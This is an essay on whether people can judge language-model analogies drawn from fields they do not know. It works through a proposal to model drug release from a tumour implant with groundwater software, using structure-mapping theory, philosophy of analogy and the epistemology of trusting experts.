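# Can people judge a language model's analogies from fields they have never worked in?

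## What a user has to check in an analogy from an unfamiliar field

An analogy is a claim that two unlike things share a pattern of relations. People use analogies to explain, persuade and solve problems. A teacher might explain electric current by comparing it to water in a pipe, and an engineer might borrow a method from another branch of engineering. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can produce analogies on request, often between two fields where few people know both. Someone who asks for help with a pharmacology problem may get an idea from hydrology and then have to decide whether to believe it.

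Shen, Druckmann and Zou (2026), in *Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning*, built a two-step procedure for generating ideas of this kind. Given a research problem, a language model first lists the objects in the problem and the relations between them, and names another field with a similar pattern. A second model call searches that field for an existing method. For a problem in drug delivery, the procedure produced an analogy with environmental engineering that paired an implant releasing an anticancer drug with a leaking underground storage tank, the drug with a contaminant, and healthy tissue with protected water resources. It listed three relations as common to both: a stationary source releases a substance into an uneven medium, the substance disperses and forms a concentration gradient, and transport pathways remove it from the area. The resulting method was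 a pair of groundwater programs, MODFLOW and MT3DMS, which together compute how a plume of contaminant moves through an aquifer. Shen and colleagues implemented four other proposals from the procedure and measured gains on them, but did not implement this one.

The source domain is the field an analogy borrows from (groundwater engineering in this example), and the target domain is the field of the problem the user wants to solve (drug delivery). A cross-domain analogy is a claim that the two fields share a pattern of relations, so that something true or useful in one may hold in the other. The mapping is the list of which thing in the source corresponds to which thing in the target (tank to implant, contaminant to drug). The transfer is whatever the user applies to the target because of the mapping, here the advice to predict drug concentrations with groundwater software. An insider has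 working knowledge of a field and an outsider lacks it, so a pharmacologist who reads this proposal is an insider to the target and an outsider to the source. Some work instead uses "source" for the field of the user's problem, including the prompts that Shen and colleagues gave their models and *Cross-Pollination Retrieval* (2026), a paper on finding transferable ideas in the scientific literature.

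### Structure mapping

Shen and colleagues took their definition of analogy from cognitive science. In *Structure-Mapping*, Gentner (1983) divided a person's knowledge of a field into objects, attributes and relations. An attribute describes one object, as in "the sun is yellow", while a relation links two or more, as in "the planet revolves around the sun". Gentner called relations that link other relations higher-order, as in "the sun's attraction causes the planet to revolve".

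Her main example is the comparison of the atom to the solar system. The mapping sends the sun to the nucleus and the planets to the electrons. The attributes then drop out, since nobody who hears the comparison expects a yellow nucleus, and the relations stay: the electron revolves around the nucleus. Not every relation survives, though. The sun is both more massive than a planet and hotter than a planet, and people carry over only the first. Gentner explained this by what she called systematicity, a preference for relations that hang together in a connected system. In the solar system the force between sun and planet is

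F = G × (mass of sun) × (mass of planet) / R²

where R is the distance between them and G is a constant. The same force equals each body's mass times its acceleration. Weaken the attraction and the distance grows; make the planet heavier than the sun and the sun does the revolving. The atom has an equation of the same form, with electric charges in place of the masses in the force term. Mass, distance, force and motion constrain one another in both systems. Temperature appears in neither set of equations, so "hotter than" has nothing to hold it in place.

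The theory distinguishes two kinds of likeness. Surface similarity is likeness in words, objects or appearance. Structural similarity is likeness in how the parts act on one another, above all in causes. Batteries and reservoirs both tend to be cylindrical, but their shape is irrelevant to the analogy between them, which holds because both store energy and release it to drive something else. Likewise, the difference in size doesn't weaken the analogy between the implant and the tank, and holding a liquid in common wouldn't strengthen it. *Cross-Pollination Retrieval* includes a similar rule in its instructions for judging analogies, which say that being liquid or large cannot count as a relation between the two fields because it describes a single thing.

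Gentner's rules for structure mapping look only at the form of the statements, so they cannot test whether an analogy's inferences are true. She intended this, because an analogy that could convey only what the hearer already found plausible would teach nothing. She wrote that whether the inferences deserve acceptance was "a separate matter". Her own example compares the atom to the solar system, but electrons do not travel in orbits as planets do, and a reader could not discover this by inspecting the mapping. In the early studies she reported, people rated as most apt the analogies for which they had written down the most relational information. An analogy can therefore seem apt because it is rich in structure, even if that structure does not exist in the target.

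### Three things to check

Before acting on the groundwater proposal, a pharmacologist has to check that the model's claims about groundwater software are true, that the relations in the analogy hold in both fields, and that the conclusion is still correct given the differences between an aquifer and a tumour.

The claims about the source are substantially correct, but the citation is wrong. Zheng, Hill and colleagues (2012), in *MT3DMS*, describe the program as a three-dimensional model of dissolved substances in saturated groundwater. It computes advection (transport by the flow), dispersion (spreading) and chemical reactions, and takes the flow from MODFLOW. Shen and colleagues cite the method as a 2005 documentation of MT3DMS by Arlen Harbaugh. The web address they give leads to a different work on the US Geological Survey's site, Harbaugh's *MODFLOW-2005* (2005). This is the manual for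 the flow program and "is limited to describing the ground-water flow capability", so it doesn't cover the movement of dissolved chemicals, which is the part a drug modeller needs. The manual for MT3DMS is by Zheng and Wang (1999), *MT3DMS*. The paper doesn't establish whether a model or a person mixed up the two, although Shen and colleagues do report that some of their models invented sources and code repositories. An outsider who followed the link would find a genuine groundwater manual with a fitting name, and would have to read its abstract with some care to notice the problem. The mistake is harmless here because the claim it was meant to support is true.

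The relations hold on the medical side too, at least in published models of drug transport. *Modelling of combination therapy using implantable anticancer drug delivery with thermal ablation* deals with just such an implant inside a solid tumour, and uses this equation for the concentration C of free drug in the fluid between the cells:

∂C/∂t + ∇·(vC) = ∇·(D∇C) + F_B + F_C − γC

The terms on the left describe how the drug's concentration changes over time and how the moving fluid carries the drug along at velocity v. The terms on the right describe diffusion, with coefficient D; exchange with proteins that bind the drug and with cells that take it up; and loss into blood capillaries and lymph vessels at rate γ. This equation belongs to the same family as those in MT3DMS. *Image-Based Modeling of Drug Delivery during Intraperitoneal Chemotherapy* treats tumour tissue as a porous medium that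 obeys Darcy's law, v = −K∇P, in which fluid flows from high pressure to low at a speed proportional to the pressure gradient. Hydrologists use the same law for water seeping through sand. The likeness between implant and tank is therefore structural and fairly deep. It also means that tumour modellers already have the mathematics, so a specialist might well accept the analogy as sound but find little use for it.

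The differences are harder to check. An aquifer exchanges water with wells, rivers and drains and receives recharge from above, whereas tissue has capillaries all through it. *Convection-Enhanced Delivery of Antiangiogenic Drugs and Liposomal Cytotoxic Drugs* treats a brain tumour's capillaries as sources of fluid distributed throughout the tissue, because the tissue measures centimetres and the gaps between capillaries measure micrometres. How much fluid enters at each point depends on the pressures on both sides of the capillary wall. These differences don't necessarily rule out the transfer. Harbaugh built MODFLOW so that programmers can add packages without changing the existing ones, and a package for capillaries may be possible, or an existing one may work. But whoever decides that has to know how the packages work and how capillaries behave.

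The two problems also differ in purpose. A cancer drug has to reach the tumour, but nobody wants the contaminant from a tank to go anywhere, and the three pairs in the published mapping include no counterpart for the tumour. This gap doesn't change the transport equations, but it does change what the user should compute. A hydrologist would usually want to know how far the plume spreads, while the user needs to know how to get a high concentration in the tumour and a low one next to it.

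### What the user's knowledge allows

People usually draw analogies from cases they already understand. Gentner (2025), in the encyclopedia entry *Analogy*, describes a person recalling such a case to make sense of a new one. She lists the criteria for judging the result: it must be structurally consistent, it must not contradict what is known about the target, and, if the person has a goal, it should be relevant to that goal. None of these criteria involves checking the facts about the source, presumably because the person already understands it. She also reports that people mostly fail to recall a structurally similar case unless it also resembles the problem on the surface. A language model can find such cases for them, which is much of its appeal, but the source it returns may be one the user has never understood. The user then has to check the source as well, without the knowledge needed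 to do it well.

How badly depends on which of the two fields the user knows.

| The user knows | Claims about the source | Relations in both fields | Survival of the differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the target (a pharmacologist) | Can look them up, but may miss errors of substance | Can check the target half | Knows how tumours behave, but not which features the method depends on |
| Only the source (a hydrogeologist) | Can check them | Can check the source half | Knows what the method assumes, but not whether tumours satisfy it |
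| Neither (an investor, say) | Can look them up, but may miss errors of substance | Can check only that the mapping is consistent on paper | Cannot check it unaided |

The pharmacologist's position is probably the most common, since people tend to ask about problems in their own field. It is also better than it may look, because many of the ways an analogy can fail depend on facts about the target field, which the pharmacologist knows. A pharmacologist will think of the capillaries at once, for example. But the pharmacologist will only think to compare the relations that the model lists. If the groundwater software relied on a condition that the model left out, the pharmacologist would not know enough hydrology to notice the omission.

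A hydrogeologist has the opposite difficulty. They would know exactly what MODFLOW assumes about the medium and its boundaries, but would have to trust someone else's claim that a tumour resembles such a medium. They are also the only reader discussed here who would probably recognise the wrong manual immediately.

An investor considering a company built on the idea can check the least. They can confirm that MT3DMS exists, that each object in the mapping has one partner, and that the stated relations make sense when they swap the partners. These checks would catch careless work, but they test only the form of the analogy, which a model that writes fluently will usually get right. Even the pharmacologist and the hydrogeologist would need to talk to each other, because the effect of the differences depends on how facts about tumours bear on the method's assumptions, and neither expert knows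 both.

### Judging analogies reliably

If an analogy is sound when it passes all three checks, a reliable judge needs two abilities. The first is discrimination, which means accepting sound analogies and rejecting unsound ones. The second is calibration, which means having confidence that matches how often the judge is right. For example, about 70% of the judgements made with 70% confidence should be correct.

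Finding an analogy useful is different from checking that it is sound. Ding, Srinivasan and colleagues (2023), in *Fluid Transformers and Creative Analogies*, asked whether people can draw inspiration from model-made analogies that are "incorrect", for instance because they lack key relations. They also describe how designers dealing with night-time violence in King's Cross compared the district to a music festival, and so came to treat a crime problem as one of entertainment. The comparison could help even if crowds in the district behave unlike festival crowds, because it gave the designers a new way to frame the problem, and they could judge their solutions separately. But a pharmacologist who uses a groundwater model to set a dose relies on its prediction, which is only as good as the analogy. High helpfulness ratings are therefore weak evidence that raters can identify sound analogies.

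Suppose a model produces 100 analogies, of which 30 are sound, and a reader accepts 24 of the sound ones. The reader's recall, the share of sound analogies accepted, is 80%. If the reader also accepts 42 of the 70 unsound analogies, only 24 of the 66 accepted analogies are sound. The reader's precision, the share of accepted analogies that are sound, is then 36%, hardly better than the 30% anyone could get by accepting everything. A second reader who accepts the same 24 sound analogies but only 14 unsound ones has a precision of 63% (24 of 38). Both readers have a recall of 80%, so a study that measured only recall would find no difference between them.

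The 42 and the 14 are cases of overreliance, which means accepting a model's output when it is wrong. More than a third of the outputs that even the better reader accepts are wrong.

Precision also depends on the model. In general,

precision = b × h / (b × h + (1 − b) × f)

where b is the share of the model's analogies that are sound, h the share of sound ones that the reader accepts, and f the share of unsound ones that the reader accepts. Give the weaker reader a model whose analogies are sound 60 times in 100, and precision goes from 36% to 67% although the reader judges no better than before. A user who mostly gets good results from a model's analogies may owe this to the model, and would find out only on a harder problem or in a field where the model does worse.

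Being well calibrated is different from being able to tell sound analogies from unsound ones. If 30 of the 100 analogies are sound, a reader who gives each one a 30% chance of being sound is perfectly calibrated but has no way to choose among them. Another reader might rank every sound analogy above every unsound one yet be 95% sure of them all, so their confidence wouldn't help them decide when to stop and ask a hydrologist.

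## What makes an argument by analogy sound, and what knowledge the check takes

Philosophers of science have long tried to say what separates a good argument by analogy from a bad one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the usual form of such an argument. The source resembles the target in some known respects and has a further feature, so the target plausibly has that feature too. In 1785, for example, Thomas Reid argued that other planets might have inhabitants because, like Earth, they orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons. The conclusion of such an argument never follows with certainty. It is hard to say when the similarities support the conclusion at all, and how much a judge has to know to tell.

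### Likenesses between fields and causes within them

Much of the current discussion starts from Mary Hesse's *Models and Analogies in Science* (1966). Hesse sorted the features of the two fields using terms from the economist John Maynard Keynes. The positive analogy consists of the features a judge knows the source and target share, and the negative analogy consists of the known differences. The neutral analogy consists of features of the source that may or may not have a counterpart in the target, and an argument by analogy is meant to settle whether one of them does.

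Physicists once compared heat to a fluid, for example. Both move from where there is more to where there is less, and this similarity is part of the positive analogy. A fluid also keeps the same total quantity as it flows. Physicists did not know at first whether heat does too, and the comparison led them to conclude that it does. By the middle of the nineteenth century, James Joule and others had shown that heat can turn into mechanical work, so conservation became part of the negative analogy.

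The neutral analogy depends on who is judging. For a pharmacologist assessing an analogy with a groundwater model, it includes questions that hydrogeologists settled long ago and omits every aquifer feature the pharmacologist has never heard of.

Hesse also distinguished likenesses between fields from causal relations within each. If the source and the target are written as two columns, with corresponding features side by side, the likenesses run horizontally and the causal relations run vertically. For example, the likeness between Earth and Mars in having moons is a horizontal relation. If having a moon helps a planet support life, that is a vertical relation. A long list of horizontal relations does not support a conclusion about life unless some of them bear on life.

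Hesse accepted an argument by analogy only if the two fields share observable features, causal relations in the source connect those features to the inferred one, and the target is not known to lack any essential property of the source. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry finds all three requirements too strict. Many productive analogies in physics rest on shared equations alone, and shared equations are also the best evidence for the groundwater analogy. Benjamin Franklin knew of no cause to appeal to when he predicted in 1749 that metal points would attract lightning. He relied on twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory, and he proposed an experiment to test for this thirteenth. Nobody can say which properties are essential without knowing what the arguer wants to conclude.

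### Bartha's two conditions

Paul Bartha, who wrote the encyclopedia entry, kept Hesse's two columns but started from the vertical relations. His book *By Parallel Reasoning* (2010) sets two conditions. The first, "prior association", requires the arguer to state a clear connection, in the source, between the shared features and the inferred one. This connection may be a cause, a proof or a strong correlation. The second, "potential for generalisation", requires that no known critical difference would stop the same connection from holding in the target.

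Bartha (2020), in *Norton's material theory of analogy*, gives an example from geometry. Among rectangles with a fixed perimeter, the square has the largest area. By analogy, among boxes with a fixed total edge length, the cube should have the largest volume. The proof for rectangles supplies the prior association. If the sides are x and y, and x + y = c, then the area is x(c − x). By calculus, this is largest when x = c/2, which makes the sides equal. The proof needs the formulas for perimeter and area, the fixed perimeter, and a theorem for finding a maximum. Bartha calls such ingredients critical factors. Boxes have a counterpart for each, so the conjecture is a good one. Boxes and rectangles differ in other ways, but none of these differences removes an ingredient of the proof.

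An argument by analogy therefore passes the test if the judge knows of at least one critical factor whose counterpart holds in the target, and of none whose counterpart fails there.

Comparing structure alone can miss errors in an analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the example of microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, which some take as a sign that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars today is frozen too, so it matches Antarctica more closely than the probably warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago. But cold makes life less likely, so the analogy with Mars today is weaker despite the closer match, and a judge who didn't know this about cold would prefer it.

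An argument that passes the test has what Bartha calls prima facie plausibility, meaning its conclusion deserves investigation. Passing doesn't establish how probable the conclusion is, let alone justify acting on it. The test covers only differences that the judge knows about, so a judge who knows little will pass more arguments. Bartha pictures the argument as a conversation between an enthusiastic advocate and a moderately sceptical critic, who presumably knows enough to object. When a language model is the advocate, the user has to be the critic, often without that knowledge.

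### The implant and the tank

To apply the test to the groundwater proposal, the user first has to write down the conclusion, because the example Shen and colleagues published describes the programs only as tools for aquifers. A reasonable version is that the programs will predict the drug's concentration at each point over time, given the implant's release rate and the properties of the tissue. Writing this takes careful reading but no knowledge of hydrogeology or pharmacology.

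Stating the prior association takes hydrogeology. The three relations that the model listed (release, spread and removal) are also true of smoke from a chimney, which groundwater programs can't predict, so they don't explain why the programs work in aquifers. The equations do. For steady flow, *Extended Dynamic Mode Decomposition for Inhomogeneous Problems* (2020) gives them as

q = −K∇h  and  ∇·(K∇h) = 0

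where h is the hydraulic head (roughly, the water level), K is how easily the ground lets water through, and q is the resulting flow. The equation on the left is Darcy's law. The one on the right means that as much water leaves any small block of ground as enters it. MT3DMS then adds the contaminant, including any that sticks to the soil or breaks down.

At least five features of the aquifer look critical. In the table, pharmacology includes knowledge of how fluid and drugs move through tissue.

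| Critical factor in the aquifer | Counterpart in a tumour | Does it hold? | Knowledge needed to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow is proportional to the pressure gradient | The same law for fluid between cells | Yes, in published models | Pharmacology |
| The flow carries the substance, which also spreads | The same for free drug | Yes, in published models | Pharmacology |
| Some of the substance sticks to soil | Drug binds to proteins and enters cells | Roughly | Both |
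| No water enters or leaves inside the block | Capillaries exchange fluid throughout the tissue | No, but a fuller version may allow for it | Both |
| The substance doesn't alter the flow | The drug kills cells and so may change the tissue | Perhaps not over a long treatment | Both |

The first two rows are enough for the positive half of the test, and a pharmacologist who knows the tumour models can confirm them without knowing any hydrogeology. Other researchers have seen the same likeness. *DuMux 3* (2019), a paper on a simulator for flow through porous materials, cites a 2012 model of how cancer drugs move through the lung, alongside work on soils and on underground storage of carbon dioxide. Helmig, who co-authored the lung model, also worked on the soil models. This makes the analogy look less far-fetched, though it doesn't show that such models predict drug concentrations well.

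The capillaries are the obvious candidate for a critical difference. In the simulation in *Extended Dynamic Mode Decomposition for Inhomogeneous Problems*, water enters a rectangular block at one end and leaves at the other, and the remaining sides let nothing through. With capillaries throughout the tissue, the flow equation in its simplest form becomes

∇·(K∇P) + L(P_c − P) = 0

where P is the fluid pressure between the cells, P_c is the effective pressure in the capillaries, and L is the leakiness of their walls. A pharmacologist would know about the leaks and might conclude that the transfer fails. A hydrogeologist would know that MODFLOW already calculates leakage between a river and the ground beneath it as a constant times the difference between two water levels, which has the same form as the new term. In principle one could put a "river" in every block of tissue. Similarly, drug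 that passes into the blood could take the place of contaminant that decays, since both disappear at a rate proportional to their concentration. The model's mapping includes neither of these pairs. It takes both fields to see that the capillaries break the simplest version of the transfer and that a fuller version may cope with them.

Both experts could miss the problem in the last row of the table. MT3DMS computes the concentrations after MODFLOW has finished, so the contaminant has no effect on the simulated flow. This is usually reasonable for a dilute contaminant in sand. But a cancer drug that works will kill cells, and the remaining tissue may let fluid through more or less easily. The hydrogeologist knows about the assumption but may not think of dying cells. The pharmacologist knows that the cells die but has no reason to suspect that the software leaves out the effect on flow. Rerunning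 MODFLOW at intervals with updated tissue properties might solve the problem, if measurements of those properties exist.

If these repairs work, the analogy passes both conditions and the idea deserves investigation, but a pharmacologist needs more than that to set a dose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry cites the philosopher Daniela Bailer-Jones, who held that we judge an analogy by how much source and target resemble each other, but a model by how well it accounts for the data. Once someone has built a drug model out of groundwater software, they can test it by comparing its predictions with measured concentrations, whether or not the body resembles a storage tank.

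### Norton's objection

John Norton, in *The Material Theory of Induction*, argues that no general test can separate good analogies from bad ones. He starts with natural analogies that misled people. Depressions on the moon look like seas but hold no water. Sound and water waves travel through a medium, so physicists wrongly supposed that light must have one too. Requiring a causal connection doesn't exclude these cases, since water does cause seas and ordinary waves do depend on a medium. Philosophers can add further conditions, but in Norton's view part of the judgement will always rest on intuition.

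An example by the philosopher Peter Achinstein, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry repeats, supports him. The relation "has the same colour as" between swans has the same logical properties as the relation "is congruent with" between line segments. Swans of one colour often gather in groups, but nobody would infer that congruent line segments do. People cannot detect the problem from the argument's form. They reject the argument because they know about swans and lines.

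Norton replaces a general test with what he calls the fact of analogy, a particular fact about both systems that justifies the inference. Galileo saw through his telescope that points of light appeared on the moon ahead of the advancing edge of sunlight and grew until they joined it. He compared them to mountain peaks on Earth that catch the sun before the plains do, and calculated that the highest lunar mountains rise about four miles. Norton takes the fact of analogy here to be that straight rays of sunlight cast the moving dark patterns on the moon, just as they cast shadows on Earth. Given that fact, the rest of the inference is geometry, so Galileo could equally have compared the moon to a person's head turning in lantern light, where the tip of the nose lights up first.

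For the implant, the fact of analogy might be that the drug in this tumour obeys a transport equation the groundwater programs can solve, and that the values in that equation stay roughly constant during treatment. If both are true, the conclusion follows without any knowledge of leaking tanks.

Norton's view leaves an outsider worse off than Bartha's does, because the right questions differ from case to case and someone has to know the fields to ask them. Bartha's conditions at least give the outsider questions to ask an expert about any analogy. Norton also observes that the false analogies in logic textbooks look false only because readers already understand the cases. A general warning about weak analogies would have done little even for an insider, such as an early nineteenth-century physicist who thought that heat was a fluid. If Norton is right, practice in judging analogies may also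 teach less than one would hope, because most of the skill is knowledge of the particular fields.

Bartha accepts much of this, including that there is no universal rule. He says he never claimed to have one, since the choice of critical factors always depends on context. He mainly objects that the fact of analogy often comes too late to be useful. We can see that the conjecture about boxes is reasonable without a theorem about shapes in any number of dimensions. Some nineteenth-century physicists compared glowing hydrogen to a tuning fork and looked for whole-number ratios between the frequencies of its light. They had no independent evidence that atoms behave like tuning forks, because that was what they were trying to find out. Although the idea failed, it was worth testing, and Bartha argues that Norton's theory can't explain why.

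Bartha's questions seem the better guide for deciding whether a model's idea deserves a week's work. Norton seems right, though, that facts about the target have to justify the idea before anyone relies on it. Bartha suggests guidelines for particular fields as a possible compromise between his view and Norton's. Archaeologists have such guidelines for interpreting ancient objects by comparison with living cultures, which they worked out over decades of dispute. But a language model can pair two fields that nobody has compared before, and no guidelines exist for those pairs.

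### Borrowing what another field has vetted

The economist Robin Hanson gives a reason for more optimism about borrowing. He thinks clever amateurs go wrong by inventing their own concepts and trusting them too much, whereas academics hold new concepts to higher standards before adopting them. He argues that someone who challenges the accepted view in a field will be right more often using established concepts from another field than using a dissenting approach from within the same field. N fields form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so someone who knows ten fields can look for such uses in 45 pairs, and someone who knows a hundred can look in 4,950. Because language models contain quite a lot of knowledge about a very wide range of fields, Hanson proposes that they examine pairs of distant fields, look for conflicts between them, and replace the conflicting views with more consistent ones. He allows that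 the models may not reason well enough yet.

Vetting a method in its own field doesn't show that it fits a new problem. Hydrogeologists have tested MT3DMS on aquifers, but those tests are weak evidence about how it would work on capillaries. Physicists understood fluids and sound waves well when they drew false conclusions from them about heat and light. If nine in ten established methods are right in their own field, and three in ten of those also fit a new problem, only 27% of the transfers would be sound. Hanson's comparison could still be correct, since home-made ideas may be sound even less often. But it is a better reason to look to other fields for ideas than to accept any particular one.

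Hanson's evidence is mainly his own career. He says most of his contributions applied knowledge from one field to another. He spent years learning those fields, so he could check both sides of a mapping, while someone who asks a language model for an analogy usually can't. He also says that each field has an expert version and a public version of its ideas, and that people outside the field resist the expert version when it differs from the one they know. The public version often omits the conditions under which an idea holds, and people need to know those conditions to look for critical differences when they judge an analogy.

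Information theory is a good test of the reply because its central results are theorems, which are about as well vetted as results can be. Claude Shannon published the theory in 1948 for communication engineers, and other fields soon took it up. By 1955 Louis de Rosa, who chaired the engineers' professional group on the subject, was asking its members whether they should extend their interests to management, biology, psychology and linguistics. Shannon (1956), in *The Bandwagon*, warned that the theory's reputation had perhaps outgrown its accomplishments. Noll, in *Claude E. Shannon*, quotes Shannon's view that the theory was "not necessarily relevant to such fields as psychology, economics, and other social sciences".

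Shannon did expect many of the concepts to prove useful in other fields, but he thought that establishing this would take slow experimental work in the new field, not just a translation of the vocabulary. For instance, only experiments on people can show whether they decode messages as an ideal receiver would. This is one expert's opinion, and he didn't say how many borrowings had failed. But another engineer, Pierce (1973), recalled in *The Early Days of Information Theory* that many of the first people to speak or write about the theory did not really understand it. He considered most of the papers published on it through 1950 irrelevant to Shannon's work. A psychologist who learned the theory from those papers could have come away with a mistaken idea of a sound field, and would have needed the mathematics to notice.

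## How an outsider can judge claims that need expertise

Someone who can't check a claim directly can ask whether its source deserves trust. A pharmacologist who knows no hydrogeology might believe a hydrogeologist's claims about MODFLOW because of that person's training and past work. Philosophers disagree about how far this kind of evidence can justify belief, and they have mostly considered human speakers.

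### Trust without the expert's reasons

The philosopher John Hardwig argued in papers from 1985 and 1991 that laypeople rely on experts blindly, but can still gain knowledge this way. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, agrees that laypeople usually lack some of the premises an expert reasons from, can't tell how strongly those premises support the conclusion, and don't know most of the facts that might count against it. But he worries that if their trust is blind, neither a layperson nor a scientist from another field could be rationally justified in it.

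He replies that a novice who lacks the expert's reasons may still have other reasons to think those reasons are good. Suppose you sit in a parked car with your eyes closed while someone nearby describes the passing traffic. You have some reason to believe the descriptions. If you then open your eyes and see that the speaker is wearing a blindfold, you lose that reason, even though you have learned nothing about the cars. Facts about a speaker can therefore matter a great deal to someone who knows nothing about the subject.

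The reply works well for the claim that MODFLOW can simulate leakage from a river, since hydrogeologists know why that is true. It works less well for a new pairing of fields. If nobody has yet worked out whether groundwater software suits tumours, the user may have nobody else's good reasons to rely on.

Whether a language model can count as an expert depends on the definition. Goldman defines an expert as someone who has many true beliefs in a field and the skill to apply them to new questions, but philosophers dispute whether language models have beliefs. *Experts: What Are They and How Can Laypeople Identify Them?* also discusses a definition of an expert as anyone who can help laypeople cognitively. A model could meet this definition without having beliefs, but the user would still have to find out whether a given model meets it, and in which fields.

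### What an argument shows a novice

Goldman imagined a novice choosing between two supposed experts who contradict each other. He listed five kinds of evidence the novice might use: the arguments the two exchange, agreement from other experts, credentials and other appraisals by third parties, signs of interest or bias, and track records.

He calls a statement esoteric if it belongs to the expert's field and the novice can't tell whether it is true, and exoteric if the novice can. For a pharmacologist, "capillaries leak fluid into the tissue" is exoteric and "a constant leakage rate is accurate enough for most river beds" is esoteric. For a hydrogeologist, the reverse is true.

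A novice can be directly justified in accepting an argument's conclusion if they see that the premises are true and support it. They can also be justified indirectly, by what they infer about the speakers from the exchange. If one expert answers every point and the other answers none, the novice may reasonably infer that the first knows more, even without following the answers. Goldman considers this real but inconclusive evidence. He gives less weight to quick, smooth replies, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can produce them without knowing much.

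With a language model, the pharmacologist can get direct justification for the target half of the mapping, but little indirect justification. Models reply quickly and smoothly whether they are right or wrong, and there is usually no opponent. The user can ask the model to attack its own proposal, but the same system then writes both sides, so the outcome is weak evidence of who knows more. (Experimenters have tested opposing arguments as an aid to judges.) A specific answer is more useful than a fluent one because the user can check it. Suppose the pharmacologist objects that capillaries leak. A reply that the framework is flexible gives them nothing to check, but if the model replies that MODFLOW computes leakage from the difference between two water levels, they can look that up or show it to a hydrogeologist.

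*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more sceptical than Goldman. It agrees that novices have little hope of settling the issue for themselves, but doubts that assessing the experts instead will reliably give them better-justified beliefs. Someone who knows one of the two fields in an analogy is a little better off than the novice in this debate, since they need to rely on the speaker only for the other field.

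### When agreement adds nothing

Goldman argues that a second expert's agreement adds no evidence for a claim if that expert would have agreed whether or not the claim was true. He gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. A thousand followers give a novice no more evidence than the guru alone, even though each of them is right as often as the guru.

Let H be the claim, X the first expert's endorsement and Y the second's. By Bayes' rule, the odds that H is true, given both endorsements, are

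odds of H beforehand × P(X | H) / P(X | not H) × P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)

The last fraction is all that the second expert adds. If Y is equally likely to follow X whether H is true or false, the fraction is 1 and Y adds nothing. This holds even if Y follows X only some of the time, say 40% of the time in both cases.

Suppose a model has produced 1,000 analogies, of which 300 are sound. The user asks the model whether each one is sound, and it approves 240 of the sound ones (80%) and 280 of the unsound ones (40%). An approved analogy has a 46% chance of being sound, up from 30%. The table shows what happens when the user gets a second opinion on the 520 approved analogies and keeps only those approved both times.

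| Second opinion | Sound ones kept | Unsound ones kept | Share sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always repeats the first | 240 | 280 | 46% |
| Repeats the first 90% of the time, true or false | 216 | 252 | 46% |
| Partly independent (approves 90% of the sound, 75% of the unsound) | 216 | 210 | 51% |
| Fully independent and as accurate as the first | 192 | 112 | 63% |

Suppose the user asks the same model about one analogy five times and gets five approvals. If the answers were independent, each would double the odds, and the chance that the analogy is sound would be 93%. If the later answers only repeat the first, the chance is still 46%.

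Asking a language model the same question again can expose some errors but probably not others. Models choose their words partly at random, so a slip in one answer, such as an invented reference, may be missing from the next. But a mistaken idea learned in training will tend to recur. In *Large language models eroding science understanding*, Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) repeatedly asked physics questions of chatbots they had set up to give fringe answers, and found that the wording changed while the meaning stayed much the same. Answers that agree can therefore all be wrong. Disagreement is more informative, since at least one of two contradictory answers must be false.

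A model from another company may be more independent, but probably not fully, because companies train their models on much of the same text. Goldman made a similar point about human experts. The philosopher John Pollock had suggested to him that a novice should treat experts as independent unless there is evidence that they aren't, and Goldman replied that two people in one field very often draw on the same third person, even when neither has influenced the other. A second opinion counts only if the novice has some reason to think that the second expert could have spotted an error the first had missed. A hydrogeologist meets this condition by working through the proposal, but not by pasting it into the same chatbot and passing on the reply.

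In *When experts disagree*, Coady accepts that going by the number of experts on each side is often a bad idea, but denies that Goldman's principle is true in general. He argues that the formal proof depends on an illegitimate assumption and that the guru and rumour examples are unconvincing. The algebra is hard to dispute, so the question is how often the two probabilities are equal. They might differ if, for instance, the followers chose their guru carefully, because their choice would then be evidence that the guru is reliable. Asking one model five times wouldn't provide this kind of evidence, since the later answers involve no choice of whom to follow.

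### Credentials, interests and track records

Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement, because an institution certifies people who have mastered the methods and facts its experts consider fundamental. A language model's closest equivalent is a test score. A high score on a hydrogeology exam would show that the model can answer typical questions about aquifers, which is some reason to trust its description of MODFLOW. The exam is unlikely to cover whether the method would work in a tumour, so the score gives much less reason to trust what the model says about the transfer.

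Evidence about interests is often easier for a novice to get. Goldman cites 1999 research which found that 38% of published studies of new cancer drugs with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A reader who knows no oncology can use that difference. The company behind a chatbot also has an interest, because it wants people to keep using the product. But that interest applies equally to sound and unsound analogies, so it may be a reason to trust all of them less, but it doesn't help the user choose among them.

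Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. To count how often an expert was right, a novice needs to know the right answers, and can sometimes learn them later. A statement that only experts can judge at one time ("esoteric") can become one that anyone can check ("exoteric"). Few people can work out whether there will be an eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it happens. Someone who can't repair an air conditioner can still tell whether it works after the repair. If an expert is repeatedly right about such things when many answers were possible, luck is a poor explanation.

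When a model transfers a method from one field to another, the result can become exoteric, or checkable by outsiders, in the same way. A pharmacologist who knows no hydrogeology can still check whether the groundwater software's predictions match measured drug concentrations. Luck is much less likely to produce a match at many points and times than a correct yes to "Is this analogy sound?"

Building a record takes a long time. If a user has tested ten of a model's transfers and three worked, a 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. By the time the user has tested enough to narrow this range, the company may have replaced the model. Quizzing the model on questions the user can already answer is quicker, but those questions come from the user's own field, and a good record in pharmacology is only weak evidence about hydrogeology.

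### Judging matters outside one's field

Ballantyne (2018), in *Epistemic Trespassing*, calls a question hybridized if answering it takes evidence or skills from two or more fields, as the groundwater question does. An epistemic trespasser, in his terms, is an expert in one field who passes judgement in another where they lack expertise. His best-known example is the chemist Linus Pauling, who won two Nobel Prizes and later claimed that very large doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure colds. Medical researchers tested high doses and did not find these effects.

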